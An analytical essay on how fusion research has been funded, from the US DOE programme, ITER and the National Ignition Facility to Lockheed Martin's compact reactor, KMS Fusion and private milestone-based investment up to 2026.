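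The department's advisers tried to work out what the smaller programme could still do. They made plans for budgets of $250 million and $275 million a year and warned that much less than $250 million would create "a very painful conflict" among the programme's goals, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee Report* (1996).

Congress was content with the new arrangement and gave the programme $27 million more for 2000 than DOE had requested. Rowberg expected this support to continue as long as the programme remained mainly scientific and its funding requests did not rise much. Congress was willing to wait a long time for fusion if the research stayed cheap, but it would not pay for the next large machine. This does not clearly support either version of the argument.

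The **National Compact Stellarator Experiment** shows that a smaller project could also lose its funding. A stellarator confines plasma with twisted magnetic coils, without the large plasma current that a tokamak needs. DOE cancelled the machine in 2008, after Princeton had made many of the parts. By then, its estimated cost had risen from $102 million to about $170 million, and its completion date had slipped from 2009 to 2013.

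### ITER and the National Ignition Facility

The stellarator's overrun was far smaller than ITER's. The Congressional Research Service reports that ITER's planners first expected to finish construction in 2016 and begin experiments in 2020, at a cost of $10 billion. In 2016 they postponed full operation to 2035 and added $5.2 billion to the estimated cost. In 2024 they postponed it to 2039 and added another $5.2 billion, for a total of roughly $20 billion.

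Even that total is uncertain, because the members mostly contribute parts instead of cash and do not all count costs the same way. In 2018, a DOE official put the full cost at $65 billion, a figure the ITER Organization disputed. ITER is an experiment meant to show that a large tokamak can sustain a plasma heated mainly by fusion, and it will not generate electricity even if it works.

Congress ended US participation in ITER in 1998, questioning whether the tokamak was the best design and whether the other partners would keep their commitments. The United States later rejoined, and the current agreement took effect in 2007. In 2025 ITER received $200 million, about a quarter of DOE's fusion science budget, and US payments are due to continue until 2040.

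The United States may have kept paying for ITER after so many missed dates for reasons other than a preference for long-horizon research. It has paid only about 9% of the cost and gets access to the results of the whole experiment, so an official could believe that ITER was badly managed and still think the remaining US share was worth paying. International commitments also make ITER harder to leave, a protection the stellarator did not have. Some fusion researchers now question whether further investment in ITER makes sense, given the progress elsewhere.

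The National Ignition Facility, the laser laboratory at Livermore, kept its funding for a different reason. Its main purpose is to help maintain US nuclear weapons. After the United States stopped testing them underground in 1992, weapons scientists needed other ways to study matter under conditions like those in a nuclear explosion, which the lasers can create on a tiny scale.

*OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, a set of figures from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, shows that, in 1992 dollars, annual spending on magnetic fusion fell from $326 million in 1995 to $202 million in 1999. Over the same period, spending on inertial fusion, which includes the laser work, rose from $165 million to $447 million. Both kinds of research were a long way from producing usable electricity, so the long wait alone cannot explain why one budget shrank while the other nearly tripled.

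The facility opened in 2009, several years late and well over budget, and missed a 2012 deadline for ignition. The government kept paying, and the facility achieved ignition in 2022. In the April 2025 experiment, the target released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, although the lasers need roughly 300 megajoules of electricity to fire. Inertial fusion research as a whole received $683 million from the weapons budget in 2025.

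Weapons scientists can learn from an experiment that falls short of ignition, so the facility was useful to its main funder long before 2022. Its funding was therefore not simply patience with a distant energy project. A power company would have had little use for the same results, so whether a project has useful intermediate results depends partly on who is paying for it.

### What was left for smaller approaches

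The large projects left little money for other kinds of fusion, such as magneto-inertial fusion, which magnetizes the fuel and then quickly compresses it. The magnetic field slows heat loss, so the compression can be less violent than in laser fusion. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed this approach for ARPA-E in 2018 and found that it had made rapid progress towards breaking even, despite receiving about 1% of the funding of magnetic and inertial confinement (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

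This is some of the best evidence that large fusion projects crowd out smaller ones, but it does not prove that the smaller ones were better investments. Technologies often improve quickly at first because their easiest problems are still unsolved, and JASON thought it was too early to judge whether magneto-inertial fusion could ever compete commercially.

Congress may not have wanted this concentration. Its committees asked for more work on alternative designs in 1974, 1978, 1979 and 1984, and again when Congress restructured the programme in 1995. But the tokamak had the best results, and as the programme shrank, it was hard to keep the largest machines running and also support newer ideas. Favouring the approach with the best results so far, as the early-results argument predicts, can therefore leave most of the money in a few very large machines.

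The pattern has continued. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in January 2025 that ITER and two American experimental facilities took about 70% of DOE's fusion science budget between 2020 and 2023. Only 1.2% of the money went to commercialisation, according to the GAO review, as quoted by Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems wants that share to grow and would benefit if it did. The figure also depends on what counts as commercialisation, since companies use plasma physics and materials research that the government funds under other headings. Still, such a small share is hard to explain if this funder mainly wanted products soon.

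### Oil prices, difficult physics and missed forecasts

Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* blames the long wait for fusion power mainly on a lack of money. It argues that fusion budgets roughly followed the price of oil, sometimes after a delay, and that the programme stagnated for twenty years because nobody invested enough to solve all the necessary problems.

The oil explanation fits the American budgets well. Fusion was also not the only field cut when the energy crisis ended. Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?* reports that federal spending on energy technology fell by nearly 80% in real terms between 1978 and 1998, with large cuts in every major category. By Rowberg's figures, magnetic fusion lost about 70% over the same period. If Congress had been especially impatient with distant projects, fusion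 should have lost more than energy technology as a whole.

For a few years, being far from the market even helped fusion get funding. The Reagan administration wanted companies to pay for technologies that were nearly ready and the government to stick to basic research. Its first budget requested $460 million for fusion, up from $396 million the year before, and cut the request for renewable energy from $654 million to $242 million. Rowberg also thinks fusion benefited from not competing with any existing source of power. These requests are the clearest sign of a long-horizon preference in the American record, but that preference had faded by the 1986 budget.

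A lack of money cannot explain the early difficulties. In the early 1950s, the Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer planned to build three machines of increasing size. He expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, he expected the third machine, essentially a prototype reactor, to be running within a decade. US funding rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958. But the first machine reached only about half the temperature he expected, and plasma escaped from both the first and second machines much faster than theory predicted.

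Researchers spent much of the next decade trying to understand why. British scientists announced in 1957 that they had achieved fusion, then withdrew the claim a few months later. In the mid-1960s it was still unclear whether anyone could confine a plasma long enough to produce useful power. More money might have helped, but physicists did not yet know which machine to build.

The American budget also does not explain why no other country has built a fusion power plant. By the late 1990s, Europe and Japan had considerably larger programmes than the United States. ITER has had far more money than any other fusion experiment, and its managers blamed the latest delay partly on defective components and the pandemic. The amount of money may still matter, but a country that had followed the 1976 plan would probably have faced some of the same difficulties.

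Missed forecasts made it harder to ask for money. Official targets and prominent predictions changed repeatedly:

| Year | Source | Target or prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Richard Post, who had led the Livermore mirror programme | Economically viable fusion by 1990 |
| 1974 | Atomic Energy Commission | Demonstration plant in the late 1990s, not the mid-1990s |
| 1976 | ERDA, at the slower pace the government chose | Demonstration plant between 2005 and 2010 |
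| 1980 | Congress | Demonstration plant in 2000 |
| 1984 | Department of Energy | Practical fusion power in 40 to 50 years |
| 1993 | Department of Energy | Demonstration plant by 2025, commercial plant by about 2040 |
| 2020 | The department's fusion advisers | Economically viable fusion by the mid-2040s |

The 1993 dates, which AIP reported at the time, depended on the budget. In 1995, a presidential panel called them reasonable if the necessary money was available. According to AIP, DOE's plan required annual spending to rise from $366 million in 1996 to $860 million in the following decade. Congress cut the budget instead, so the lack of a plant is weak evidence about whether the panel understood the physics.

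Other dates slipped while funding was increasing. In 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission pushed back the date for its demonstration plant, and Congress responded by authorising more spending. But Rowberg sees a turning point in the 1980s, with the realisation that a commercial plant was still several decades away. After that, Congress stopped naming target dates and its financial support declined.

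This part of the history supports the early-results argument best. Measured results kept improving through the 1980s and early 1990s, but the expected date of a power plant moved further away, and Congress cared about the date. But a sensible funder should also value a project less when its payoff moves from 20 years away to 50. At a 5% discount rate, that delay alone reduces the present value by more than three quarters. The cuts could have been a reasonable response to bad news about timing, made easier by cheap oil and pressure on the federal budget.

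### Should governments still pay for fusion electricity?

Some economists think governments have been too patient with fusion. *Nuclear fusion research shifts focus* (Dering, Wimmers and colleagues, 2026), a report from the German economic institute DIW Berlin, argues that the promise of abundant energy has justified large public budgets since the 1950s without real progress towards commercial use. It mentions an old joke in the field, the "fusion constant", that the breakthrough is always 20 to 40 years away.

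The DIW team compared four leading private companies with large public projects and concluded that the companies were increasingly focusing on components such as magnets and lasers, which they could sell for other purposes in the short or medium term. The team wants German research policy to build on this work and drop the goal of generating electricity. That would turn a transformative project into something closer to piecemeal development. Claudia Kemfert, one of the economists, would prioritize technologies such as energy storage, which the energy transition needs now.

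They state the long-horizon complaint directly, and some European spending supports it. The European Union set aside €5.6 billion for ITER alone between 2021 and 2027. Dering and colleagues also show that for decades nuclear energy received more research money in wealthy countries than any other kind of energy, but those statistics combine fusion with conventional nuclear power, so they cannot show how much of the advantage belonged to fusion.

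Fusion researchers commonly answer this criticism by saying that fusion stayed 30 years away because governments did not fund the work that the forecasts assumed, and that the physics was never shown to be impossible. Columbia Engineering's page makes the same argument, though not in reply to DIW. The argument is a fair objection to using every missed date as evidence against fusion, but it is a weaker reply to the DIW team's point about unsolved engineering problems. Even with a fusion gain above 1, a power plant will need materials that survive intense heat, a reliable fuel supply and a way to extract the energy.

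The two sides also disagree about what public money is for. The DIW team compares fusion with technologies that could cut emissions soon. The 1995 American panel wanted to keep several energy options open because the world's needs by mid-century were uncertain. Its argument justifies some spending on fusion even if success is unlikely, but the right amount still depends on the chance of success, which can't be estimated from the budget history.

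## Lockheed Martin's compact fusion reactor

Lockheed Martin could pay for fusion research without asking Congress for money every year, so people often cite its compact reactor as an exception to the early-results argument. The company supported the project for most of a decade, then cancelled it without having built a working reactor.

### From announcement to cancellation

The project began in 2010 at Skunk Works, the Lockheed Martin division that developed the U-2 spy plane and the F-117 stealth aircraft. Thomas McGuire, who led the project, had first studied fusion as a way to send spacecraft to Mars faster. Skunk Works usually keeps quiet about a project until it is certain the project works, according to eWeek's *Lockheed Martin Claims Sustainable Fusion Is Within Its Grasp*. But the team gave a public talk about this one in February 2013, at a Google event called Solve for X.

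Lockheed Martin made its main announcement in an October 2014 press release, claiming that it could develop and deploy a compact reactor in as little as ten years (Lockheed Martin, 2014). McGuire said the small size would let his team design, build and test a reactor in less than a year. NS Energy's *Lockheed Martin working on compact nuclear fusion reactor concept* (2014) reported that the team expected to have a prototype in five years, after several of these cycles.

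McGuire was more modest when he spoke to journalists. He admitted that after four years the project was still at a very early stage, according to The Engineer's *New details on compact fusion reveal scale of challenge*. Physics Today's *Lockheed Martin looking for compact fusion reactor partners* (2014) reports that he said the company had publicized the project to find research partners. His team had fewer than ten people, according to Popular Science's *Lockheed’s Fusion Promise*.

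The team had run its test machine about 200 times, and McGuire described the plasma as very stable. But he would not give its temperature, density or confinement time, which other physicists needed to judge the claim. Physics Today collected some of their reactions. Ian Hutchinson of MIT was highly sceptical and thought the team was ignoring the basic physics of magnetic confinement. Mike Zarnstorff of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory said that physicists had explored similar ideas before, but that the team might have found new ways around the old problems.

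In May 2016 Rob Weiss, who ran Skunk Works, said the company would increase its investment. By 2017 the date for a prototype had slipped to the mid-2020s, according to The War Zone's *Skunk Works’ Exotic Fusion Reactor Program Moves Forward* (2019). In July 2019 Weiss's successor, Jeff Babione, said a much larger and more powerful test machine, T5, would start up by the end of the year.

Public updates stopped soon afterwards. In August 2023 a senior executive confirmed that Skunk Works had cancelled the project at least three years earlier, as Trimble reported in the Aviation Week article *Skunk Works Halted Nuclear Fusion Effort Before 2021*. It is unclear why the company cancelled it, or whether T5 ever ran.

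### Why the reactor could be small

The design depended on a ratio called beta, which compares the pressure of the plasma with the pressure of the magnetic field that holds it:

$$\beta = \frac{p}{B^2/2\mu_0}$$

Here *p* is the plasma pressure, *B* is the strength of the field and $\mu_0$ is a physical constant. McGuire put the limit for an average tokamak at about 5%, and compared a tokamak to a bicycle tyre that will burst with too much air. He wanted his reactor to reach 100%, where the two pressures are equal.

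At a given temperature, the fusion power from each cubic metre of plasma rises with the square of the pressure. Raising beta from 5% to 100% in the same magnetic field would therefore multiply the power by 400. A designer could use that gain to make the machine smaller, the magnets weaker, or both.

McGuire combined two older ideas, the magnetic cusp and the magnetic mirror, to hold plasma at such a high pressure. In a cusp, the field curves so that it gets stronger as the plasma pushes outwards, and this pushes the plasma back. Physicists had largely abandoned cusps after the 1970s because particles leaked out through the gaps between the fields. McGuire put the cusps inside a magnetic mirror, the type of machine that DOE mothballed at Livermore in 1986. He expected the mirror to return most of the escaping particles to the plasma.

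This arrangement required magnets inside the reactor vessel, where hot plasma could strike their supports and neutrons could damage the magnets. McGuire estimated that the magnets would need 80 to 150 centimetres of shielding. Neutrons penetrate just as far in a small reactor as in a large one, so the shielding limits how small the machine can be.

In 2014, Lockheed Martin described a reactor that would fit on a large truck. *Compact Fusion Reactor, CFR* (McGuire, 2015) presented two designs that would each produce 200 megawatts of heat. The core of the first would weigh 230 tonnes. The second used more cautious assumptions, including a blanket two metres thick to absorb the neutrons, and its core would weigh 1,900 tonnes. That is less than a tenth of the weight of ITER, but too heavy for a truck.

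Steven Cowley, then the head of Britain's national fusion laboratory, asked for more data and questioned whether such a small machine could work. Experience with other fusion devices suggested to him that doubling a machine's size makes it about eight times better at holding heat. Lockheed Martin promised a 90% reduction in size. By Cowley's rule, a machine with a tenth of the volume would hold heat about a tenth as well, and one with a tenth of the width about a thousandth as well.

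High beta could make up for some of this, because a denser plasma does not have to stay confined for as long. Cowley's rule also came from other types of machine and might not apply to this one. But he was relying on experiments, while McGuire's team had not yet shown that its design could reach high beta.

### What the team measured and what it predicted

McGuire's 2015 slides included results from 482 runs of a machine called T4. The plasma collected in the intended parts of the magnetic field, and at higher power it began to fill the outer regions. But less than 10% of the gas was ionised, and the electrons did not get noticeably hotter as the heating power increased.

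The next year, McGuire, Font and Qerushi (2016), in *Lockheed Martin Compact Fusion Reactor Concept, Confinement Model and T4B Experiment*, set out what they expected from a better-heated machine called T4B and from the eventual reactor, TX. Only the T4 figures in this table are measurements:

| | T4, measured | T4B, predicted | TX reactor, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating power | Up to 15 kilowatts | 1 megawatt | 40 megawatts, to start it |
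| Plasma volume (cubic metres) | 0.33 | 0.2 | 16.3 |
| Particles per cubic metre | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Electron temperature (electronvolts) | 10 to 25 | 250 | 12,600 |
| Ion temperature (electronvolts) | Not given | 75 | 9,600 |
| Magnetic field at beta of 1 (tesla) | Not reached | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Energy stored in the plasma | Not given | 1,170 joules | 51 megajoules |

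One electronvolt corresponds to about 11,600 degrees, so T4B's ions would reach about 900,000 degrees and the reactor's about 110 million. The reactor's plasma would also store about 44,000 times as much energy, mostly because its magnets are stronger. When beta is 1, plasma pressure rises with the square of the magnetic field, so going from 0.1 to 2.3 tesla raises the pressure about 530 times. The plasma would also have about 80 times the volume.

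T4 was much further from a reactor. It held its heat for between 4 and 100 millionths of a second, a duration called the confinement time. The planned reactor would store 51 megajoules and lose 51 megawatts, so its confinement time would have to be about one second, at least 10,000 times as long. The product of density and confinement time, which Lawson identified as crucial, would have to be at least 50 million times higher than in T4.

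T4 was meant only to study how the plasma arranged itself, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for this reason. But it gave little support to the promise of a prototype within five years. If the field around T4's plasma was about 0.1 tesla, as planned for T4B, the electrons' pressure was only about a ten-thousandth of the magnetic pressure. T4 therefore did not test the high-beta state that was supposed to make the reactor small.

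T4B would have been a better test because it was supposed to measure the boundary between the plasma and the magnetic field, though in a much colder plasma. The predictions depended heavily on the thickness of this boundary, because much of the heat escapes there. By the team's formulas, a boundary twice as thick would raise the reactor's losses from 51 to about 83 megawatts if nothing else changed. The fusion reactions would still supply only 51 megawatts to keep the plasma hot, so it would cool.

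T4B would not have tested the shielding on the magnet supports. It didn't need any, because so little heat would escape there at low temperatures. In the reactor, the shielding had to reduce the plasma density at the supports about a hundredfold. A successful T4B would have been good news, but a funder would still have faced most of the risk.

### How a defence contractor can pay for such work

American defence contractors pay for research in three main ways, according to GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2020). Under a research contract, the Defense Department sets the goals and provides the money. A company can also spend its own capital and try to earn it back from later sales. Or it can do independent research and development, in which it chooses its own projects and recovers part of the cost through its government contracts. The department reimburses contractors about $4–5 billion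 a year for this independent research.

The company recovers research costs by adding them to general expenses such as accounting and legal staff, then spreading the total across its contracts as overhead. Suppose government contracts make up 70% of a company's business and cover their full share of overhead. A $10 million research project would then cost the company about $3 million. In practice, the share the government pays depends on rates the company negotiates with the department.

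The department does not choose the projects. Under the rules GAO described, a large contractor had to list each project in a government database and show that it was of potential interest to the military. A compact reactor would probably have qualified, since Lockheed Martin suggested that it could power an aircraft carrier. The department rarely rejects much of what contractors plan to spend. In one set of negotiations covering $14.4 billion of planned research, it removed 1.4% of the cost.

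There is no public evidence that Lockheed Martin paid for its fusion project in this way. It may have used its own capital or a mixture of the two. Only certain Defense Department staff can search the database, and it might not reveal the project's cost, because GAO found that many entries listed an estimated cost of $1. If the company recovered some of the money, taxpayers shared the risk of a project that no public agency had chosen, and the case is weaker evidence that private companies will fund long-horizon research.

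Most independent research money appears to go to near-term work, though it seems well suited to long-horizon projects. GAO examined a sample of projects completed between 2014 and 2018 and classed 67% as incremental (lower-risk work for products in the near future) and only 14% as disruptive (riskier work that might lead to a breakthrough in the long term). It could not classify the rest. The Defense Department is often a contractor's main customer, so contractors have good reason to work on things it may soon buy.

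GAO counted projects because its cost data were unreliable, so a few expensive long-term projects could account for much more than 14% of the money. The Lexington Institute's *Five Ways GAO Fails To Understand Defense Industry Independent R&D* also objects that GAO did not look at secret research. The institute receives money from defence contractors, but the objection is reasonable, since some of the most ambitious military research may well be secret.

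### Was Lockheed Martin a patient funder?

Lockheed Martin showed some patience. It kept funding the project for years after McGuire admitted the work was at an early stage, and it started building T5 after the prototype's schedule had slipped by about five years. A contract that ended at the first missed deadline would have stopped the project sooner.

However, this patience probably cost the company little. McGuire had fewer than ten people in 2014 and was advertising 14 jobs in 2015. At an assumed $300,000 per person, a staff of 25 would have cost $7.5 million a year, while the company's annual sales were over $40 billion. The machines would have added to this, but the company could afford to wait without much risk. Congress was similarly patient with its smaller fusion programme after 1996.

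Lockheed Martin also promised a machine within a year and a prototype within five, and never presented the reactor as something that needed a patient funder. In 2015 McGuire planned four more test machines before the prototype. T5 would show high beta, T6 would reach higher power and temperature, T7 would reproduce reactor conditions with deuterium, and T8 would briefly ignite a deuterium-tritium plasma. To have a prototype by 2019, the team would have had to finish about one machine a year, with almost no setbacks.

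The project did not come close to that pace. *Overview of the Lockheed Martin Compact Fusion Reactor (CFR) T4B Experiment* (2016) gives T4B's first goal as producing a plasma suitable for heating experiments. McGuire's *Overview of the Lockheed Martin Compact Fusion Reactor (CFR) Project* (2019), which describes the T4B and T5 experiments, gives the same first goal for T4B. T5 was still under construction in the summer of 2019.

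The plan was a transformative project with staged tests, although it looks like piecemeal development. Nobody would have bought T5 or T6, since their only value was to show whether the next machine was worth building. The company's publicity also fits the complaint that long-horizon research comes with grand promises. Lockheed Martin was looking for partners at the time, so it had a reason to make the project sound close to success.

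The cancellation could support either side. If T4B or T5 showed that the plasma leaked too much heat, the company was right to stop, like the funder in the two-stage example. If the results were encouraging and managers wanted a quicker return, the cancellation would be a clear case of early-results preference. The company stopped at about the time it had first promised a prototype, which fits both explanations. Choosing between them would require the results of the last experiments and the managers' reasons.

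Exceptions like this one are hard to count. Lockheed Martin kept the cancellation quiet for about three years, and without the publicity of 2013 and 2014, outsiders might never have heard of the project. Other companies may have started and dropped similar projects in secret, so the known examples probably understate how often companies try long-horizon research. They are also weak evidence of how long companies usually stick with it.

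### KMS Fusion

An American company had tried to develop fusion power with private money four decades earlier. Kip Siegel founded KMS Industries in 1967, and two years later his consultant, the physicist Keith Brueckner, told him about a way to compress fusion fuel with a laser. Brueckner calculated that a pulse of about 1,000 joules might be enough to ignite the fuel. Siegel sold several of his other businesses to pay for the work and set up KMS Fusion in Michigan in 1971.

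Like Lockheed Martin, he promised quick results. He said fusion power would be on the market within a few years. In its 1975 business plan, the company aimed to break even in 1976 and have a pilot plant running by 1981.

In May 1974 KMS Fusion detected neutrons from fuel pellets that it had compressed with a laser, the first published success of this kind. But the best shots produced only about 300,000 neutrons, or less than a millionth of a joule of fusion energy. Brueckner had predicted about a thousand times as much. Scientists at Livermore had predicted the yield almost exactly, using a secret computer program based partly on their weapons work. Brueckner concluded that the company needed a much larger laser than it could afford, and he left that autumn.

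An investor whose milestone was to detect any fusion neutrons would have paid for the next stage, while one who required the number Brueckner predicted would have stopped. McGuire's 200 stable runs pose a similar problem, because a stable plasma is a real achievement but does not show whether the reactor will hold enough heat. An intermediate result is most useful when the funder can compare it with a prediction that must hold for the project to succeed.

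By early 1975 Siegel was spending much of his time in Washington asking for government money. That March he had a stroke while testifying to a congressional committee and died a few hours later. His life insurance kept the company going until federal contracts arrived, which had brought in $22 million by February 1978. After reviewing the first two contracts, DOE decided to leave fusion power to the national laboratories.

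KMS Fusion is an even weaker example of patient funding than Lockheed Martin, because its private money ran out about four years after it opened. Government work kept it in business until 1990, long after it had stopped trying to build a power plant. It had become very good at making the tiny fuel capsules used in laser experiments, which the national laboratories needed. Lockheed Martin's project had no comparable product to sell while it developed the reactor.

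## Private and milestone-based fusion funding since 2014

When Lockheed Martin announced its reactor in 2014, only a few American companies were working on fusion. By July 2026, fusion companies around the world had reported raising $14.24 billion, most of it in the previous five years. Their investors have seen some advances and several missed target dates, and it is possible to check roughly how investment changed after each.

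### Did the money follow results?

The Fusion Industry Association, the fusion companies' trade body, surveys them every summer. The figures up to 2025 come from its report *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025). The last row comes from *The 2026 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2026), CleanTech Alliance's copy of the association's press release.

| Survey year | Raised ($ billion) | Of which public money ($ billion) | Largest rounds and main results |
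|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2021 | 1.9 | 0.09 | |
| 2022 | 2.9 | 0.03 | Magnet test; Commonwealth Fusion Systems 1.8, Helion 0.5 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 0.16 | Ignition at the National Ignition Facility |
| 2024 | 0.9 | 0.15 | |
| 2025 | 2.6 | 0.37 | Pacific Fusion 0.9, Helion 0.43 |
| 2026 | 4.5 | No split given | Commonwealth Fusion Systems 0.86, Proxima Fusion 0.52, Helion 0.47, Inertia 0.45 |

The first row goes back to the 1990s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). The companies report their own figures, and the 2026 survey was the first to count investment in firms preparing to go public, which added hundreds of millions of dollars.

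The magnet test is the clearest case of funding following a result. In September 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) and MIT tested a large magnet made from the superconducting tape that allows smaller tokamaks. CFS raised $1.8 billion before the end of the year. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, told Congress that the test had helped the company raise this money (*Written Testimony of Dr. Bob Mumgaard*, 2025). Shankland (2026) makes the stronger claim that the test "unlocked" the round, in a post on the company's blog titled *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*.

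Shankland also quotes CFS's chief scientist, who recalls that the physicists reviewing SPARC, the company's planned tokamak, worried only about whether anyone could build the magnets. If that is right, the test settled the main doubt when CFS had barely broken ground at the site. Investors learned much less from KMS Fusion's first neutrons and Lockheed Martin's 200 stable runs.

Fusion companies, however, raised half as much in the survey year of the December 2022 ignition result as in the year before, and even less in the next. But in *Fusion cash is everywhere. Is a breakthrough coming?* (Marshall, Camacho and Dabbs, 2025), the physicist Mike Campbell calls ignition one of the main reasons for the recent investment, and two companies have a direct connection to it. A founder of Inertia Enterprises, which wants to develop Livermore's laser method, led the ignition team. In *Written Testimony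 of Will Regan, Ph.D* (2025), Pacific Fusion's co-founder told Congress that ignition and two other advances of 2022 had led him and his partners to start the company in 2023. Together they have raised about $1.35 billion, so ignition may have attracted money mainly by inspiring new companies, which took two or three years.

A few deals account for much of each year's total. CFS and Helion raised about four fifths of the money in the 2022 survey, and the four largest rounds made up half of the 2026 total. The survey also counts Pacific Fusion's $900 million in a single year, although investors are paying it in instalments. Without that round, the 2025 total would be about $1.7 billion, still nearly double the year before. One investor's change of mind could therefore reverse the trend in a given year.

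### Cheap capital, data centres and China

Interest rates could explain the early part of this pattern. US rates were close to zero in 2021 and above 5% by the middle of 2023, and fusion funding fell as they rose. Helion, a company in Washington state, raised $500 million in the same autumn as CFS's large round, for a design that does not use CFS's magnets. Helion had its own result to show, a prototype that had reached 100 million degrees, but low rates would have helped both companies. The amount raised each year fell twice in a row, so the Fusion Industry Association's claim that funding grew even when the wider economy tightened is true only of the running total. Low rates don't explain the recovery in 2025, when rates were still far above their 2021 level.

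Data centres are a better explanation for the recovery. AI companies need a lot of steady electricity, and some are buying it from fusion companies in advance. Microsoft signed a contract with Helion in 2023. Google agreed in 2025 to buy 200 megawatts from CFS's first power plant, and both Google and Nvidia invested in the company's $863 million round that summer. According to Power Magazine's *OpenAI in Talks with Helion to Secure Fusion Energy*, OpenAI has discussed buying as much as 50 gigawatts from Helion by 2035. In the two-stage example, this demand raises the payoff without changing the odds of success, so investors could reasonably spend more on the same physics. The effect wasn't immediate, since the survey year after the Microsoft contract was the weakest of all.

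These contracts are weak evidence that the buyers expect the plants to work, because a customer that pays only for the electricity it receives risks little by signing. Helion must pay Microsoft penalties if it misses its deadline, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*, and Microsoft says it will bring its own power to the area even if fusion fails. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate sustainability at the University of Michigan, calls the deal a clever new form of greenwashing.

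Private investment is harder to connect to rivalry with China. Regan cites estimates that Chinese state-backed bodies have put between $6.5 billion and $13 billion into fusion since 2023. He and Mumgaard both cited China's spending when asking Congress for more money. Mumgaard also claimed that 85% of private fusion investment had gone to American companies, and that Chinese companies had attracted more investment than American ones for three years running. These claims cannot both be true of the same set of companies. A separate count in ANS's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025) puts the American share at about 53%, with China second. Rivalry might encourage private investors if they expect governments to subsidise the first plants, but by 2025 public money made up only 8% of the funding companies had reported to the Fusion Industry Association.

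### How payment by results works

Under the US Department of Energy's milestone programme, each company agrees on milestones towards the design of a pilot power plant and finds the money to reach them. The government pays a limited share of the cost after the company succeeds. In May 2023 the department chose eight companies, including CFS, and announced $46 million for the first 18 months. Mumgaard points out that the companies carry all the financial, scientific and scheduling risk.

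Taxpayers therefore lose little if a company fails, but a company with no money cannot reach its first milestone. The programme suits firms that private investors already support, and does little for a project whose first result is years away. It is also small, since $46 million divided equally comes to less than $6 million per company, or under 1% of what CFS raised in its 2025 round. Mumgaard supports the programme but says it is far too small to attract significant new private capital, and he wants about $2 billion for it. Marshall and colleagues report that a department official described "great progress" in June 2025. A list of the milestones each company had met and missed would be more useful to other funders.

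Pacific Fusion's investors also pay by results, but they committed the money in advance. Regan describes the $900 million as "milestone-based, tranched" funding, meaning that investors release each instalment when the company reaches an agreed goal. The two overall goals he gives are a demonstration machine that achieves "net facility gain" by 2030, releasing more fusion energy than it initially stores, and a commercial power plant by the mid-2030s. At least some of the instalments must depend on steps reached before that machine works, because the company needs money to build it.

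Investors usually keep the terms of such deals private, though the terms determine how well the deals protect them. Pacific Fusion plans to crush small containers of fuel with electrical pulses from more than 150 truck-sized modules firing together. It can test a single module long before it builds the rest. A good result would show that the electrical system works, but would show much less about whether the fuel will burn as predicted. If passing that test released a large tranche of funding, investors would still bear most of the scientific risk.

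The company benefits from not having to look for new investors every year or two. General Fusion, a Canadian company, laid off about a quarter of its staff in 2025 when it ran short of cash, although it had just started up a new test machine. It recovered by going public in July 2026, which raised $150 million.

Green Prophet's *A billion dollar bet on Pacific Fusion's New Mexico campus* (2026) reports that Pacific Fusion broke ground in August on a $1 billion site in Albuquerque. The company has also agreed to work with the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, which could use the machine's bursts of fusion for research. Like the National Ignition Facility, the machine might therefore be useful to the agency even if it never leads to a power plant.

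### ARPA-E and the money that followed its grants

ARPA-E has put about $134 million into fusion since 2014, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* (2026). In April 2026, just after the White House proposed cutting the agency's overall budget by 43%, ARPA-E promised to spend roughly the same amount again over 18 months. Its director, Conner Prochaska, explained the agency's role by saying that "private capital scales what it can already see." Here a public funder is using the early-results argument to justify grants for work that investors cannot yet judge.

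ARPA-E says its fusion projects have attracted more than $1.5 billion in private follow-on funding, or about $11 for each dollar it spent. Fusion Energy Base's *ARPA-E Bets Big on Fusion* reports that the grants produced seven companies. It also quotes Andrew Holland, head of the Fusion Industry Association, who traces much of the growth in private fusion investment to the agency. Holland represents companies that receive these grants and want more.

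The follow-on figure does not measure how much investment the grants caused. ARPA-E and investors both try to pick promising teams, so some of these teams would have raised money anyway. Investment in the whole industry also rose sharply after 2021. If the recipients would have raised $1.4 billion without any grants, ARPA-E was responsible for only $100 million, but it could still report $1.5 billion.

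A better test would compare teams that narrowly won a grant with teams that narrowly missed one. Anna Goldstein's small study of ARPA-E's 2010 start-ups found that they had no clear advantage in raising venture capital, but it is weak evidence about fusion because the agency did not start its fusion programme until 2014. The grants may have mattered more in fusion, where start-ups had few other sources of early money. Regan himself helped to launch the fusion programme before he became a founder.

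### Missed dates and what happened to the money

None of the leading private machines has yet produced more energy than it consumes:

| Machine | Earlier promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC (CFS) | Running in 2025 | About 80% complete in July; aiming for a fusion gain above 1 in 2027 |
| Polaris (Helion) | Net electricity as soon as 2024 | Running, but has not produced net electricity |
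| Orion (Helion) | Electricity for Microsoft by 2028 | Under construction; full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| Demonstration System (Pacific Fusion) | Net facility gain by 2030 | Construction started in August |

CFS has made steady progress since its first date slipped. It has tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets, which perform almost identically. In January its marketing chief said it would switch SPARC on in 2027, according to LA Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026). Shankland wrote in August that operations would start "in coming months". The company described SPARC as over 70% complete in September 2025 and about 80% complete in July 2026. At that pace SPARC would be finished in early 2028, though construction rarely proceeds evenly and the company may count some parts differently from others.

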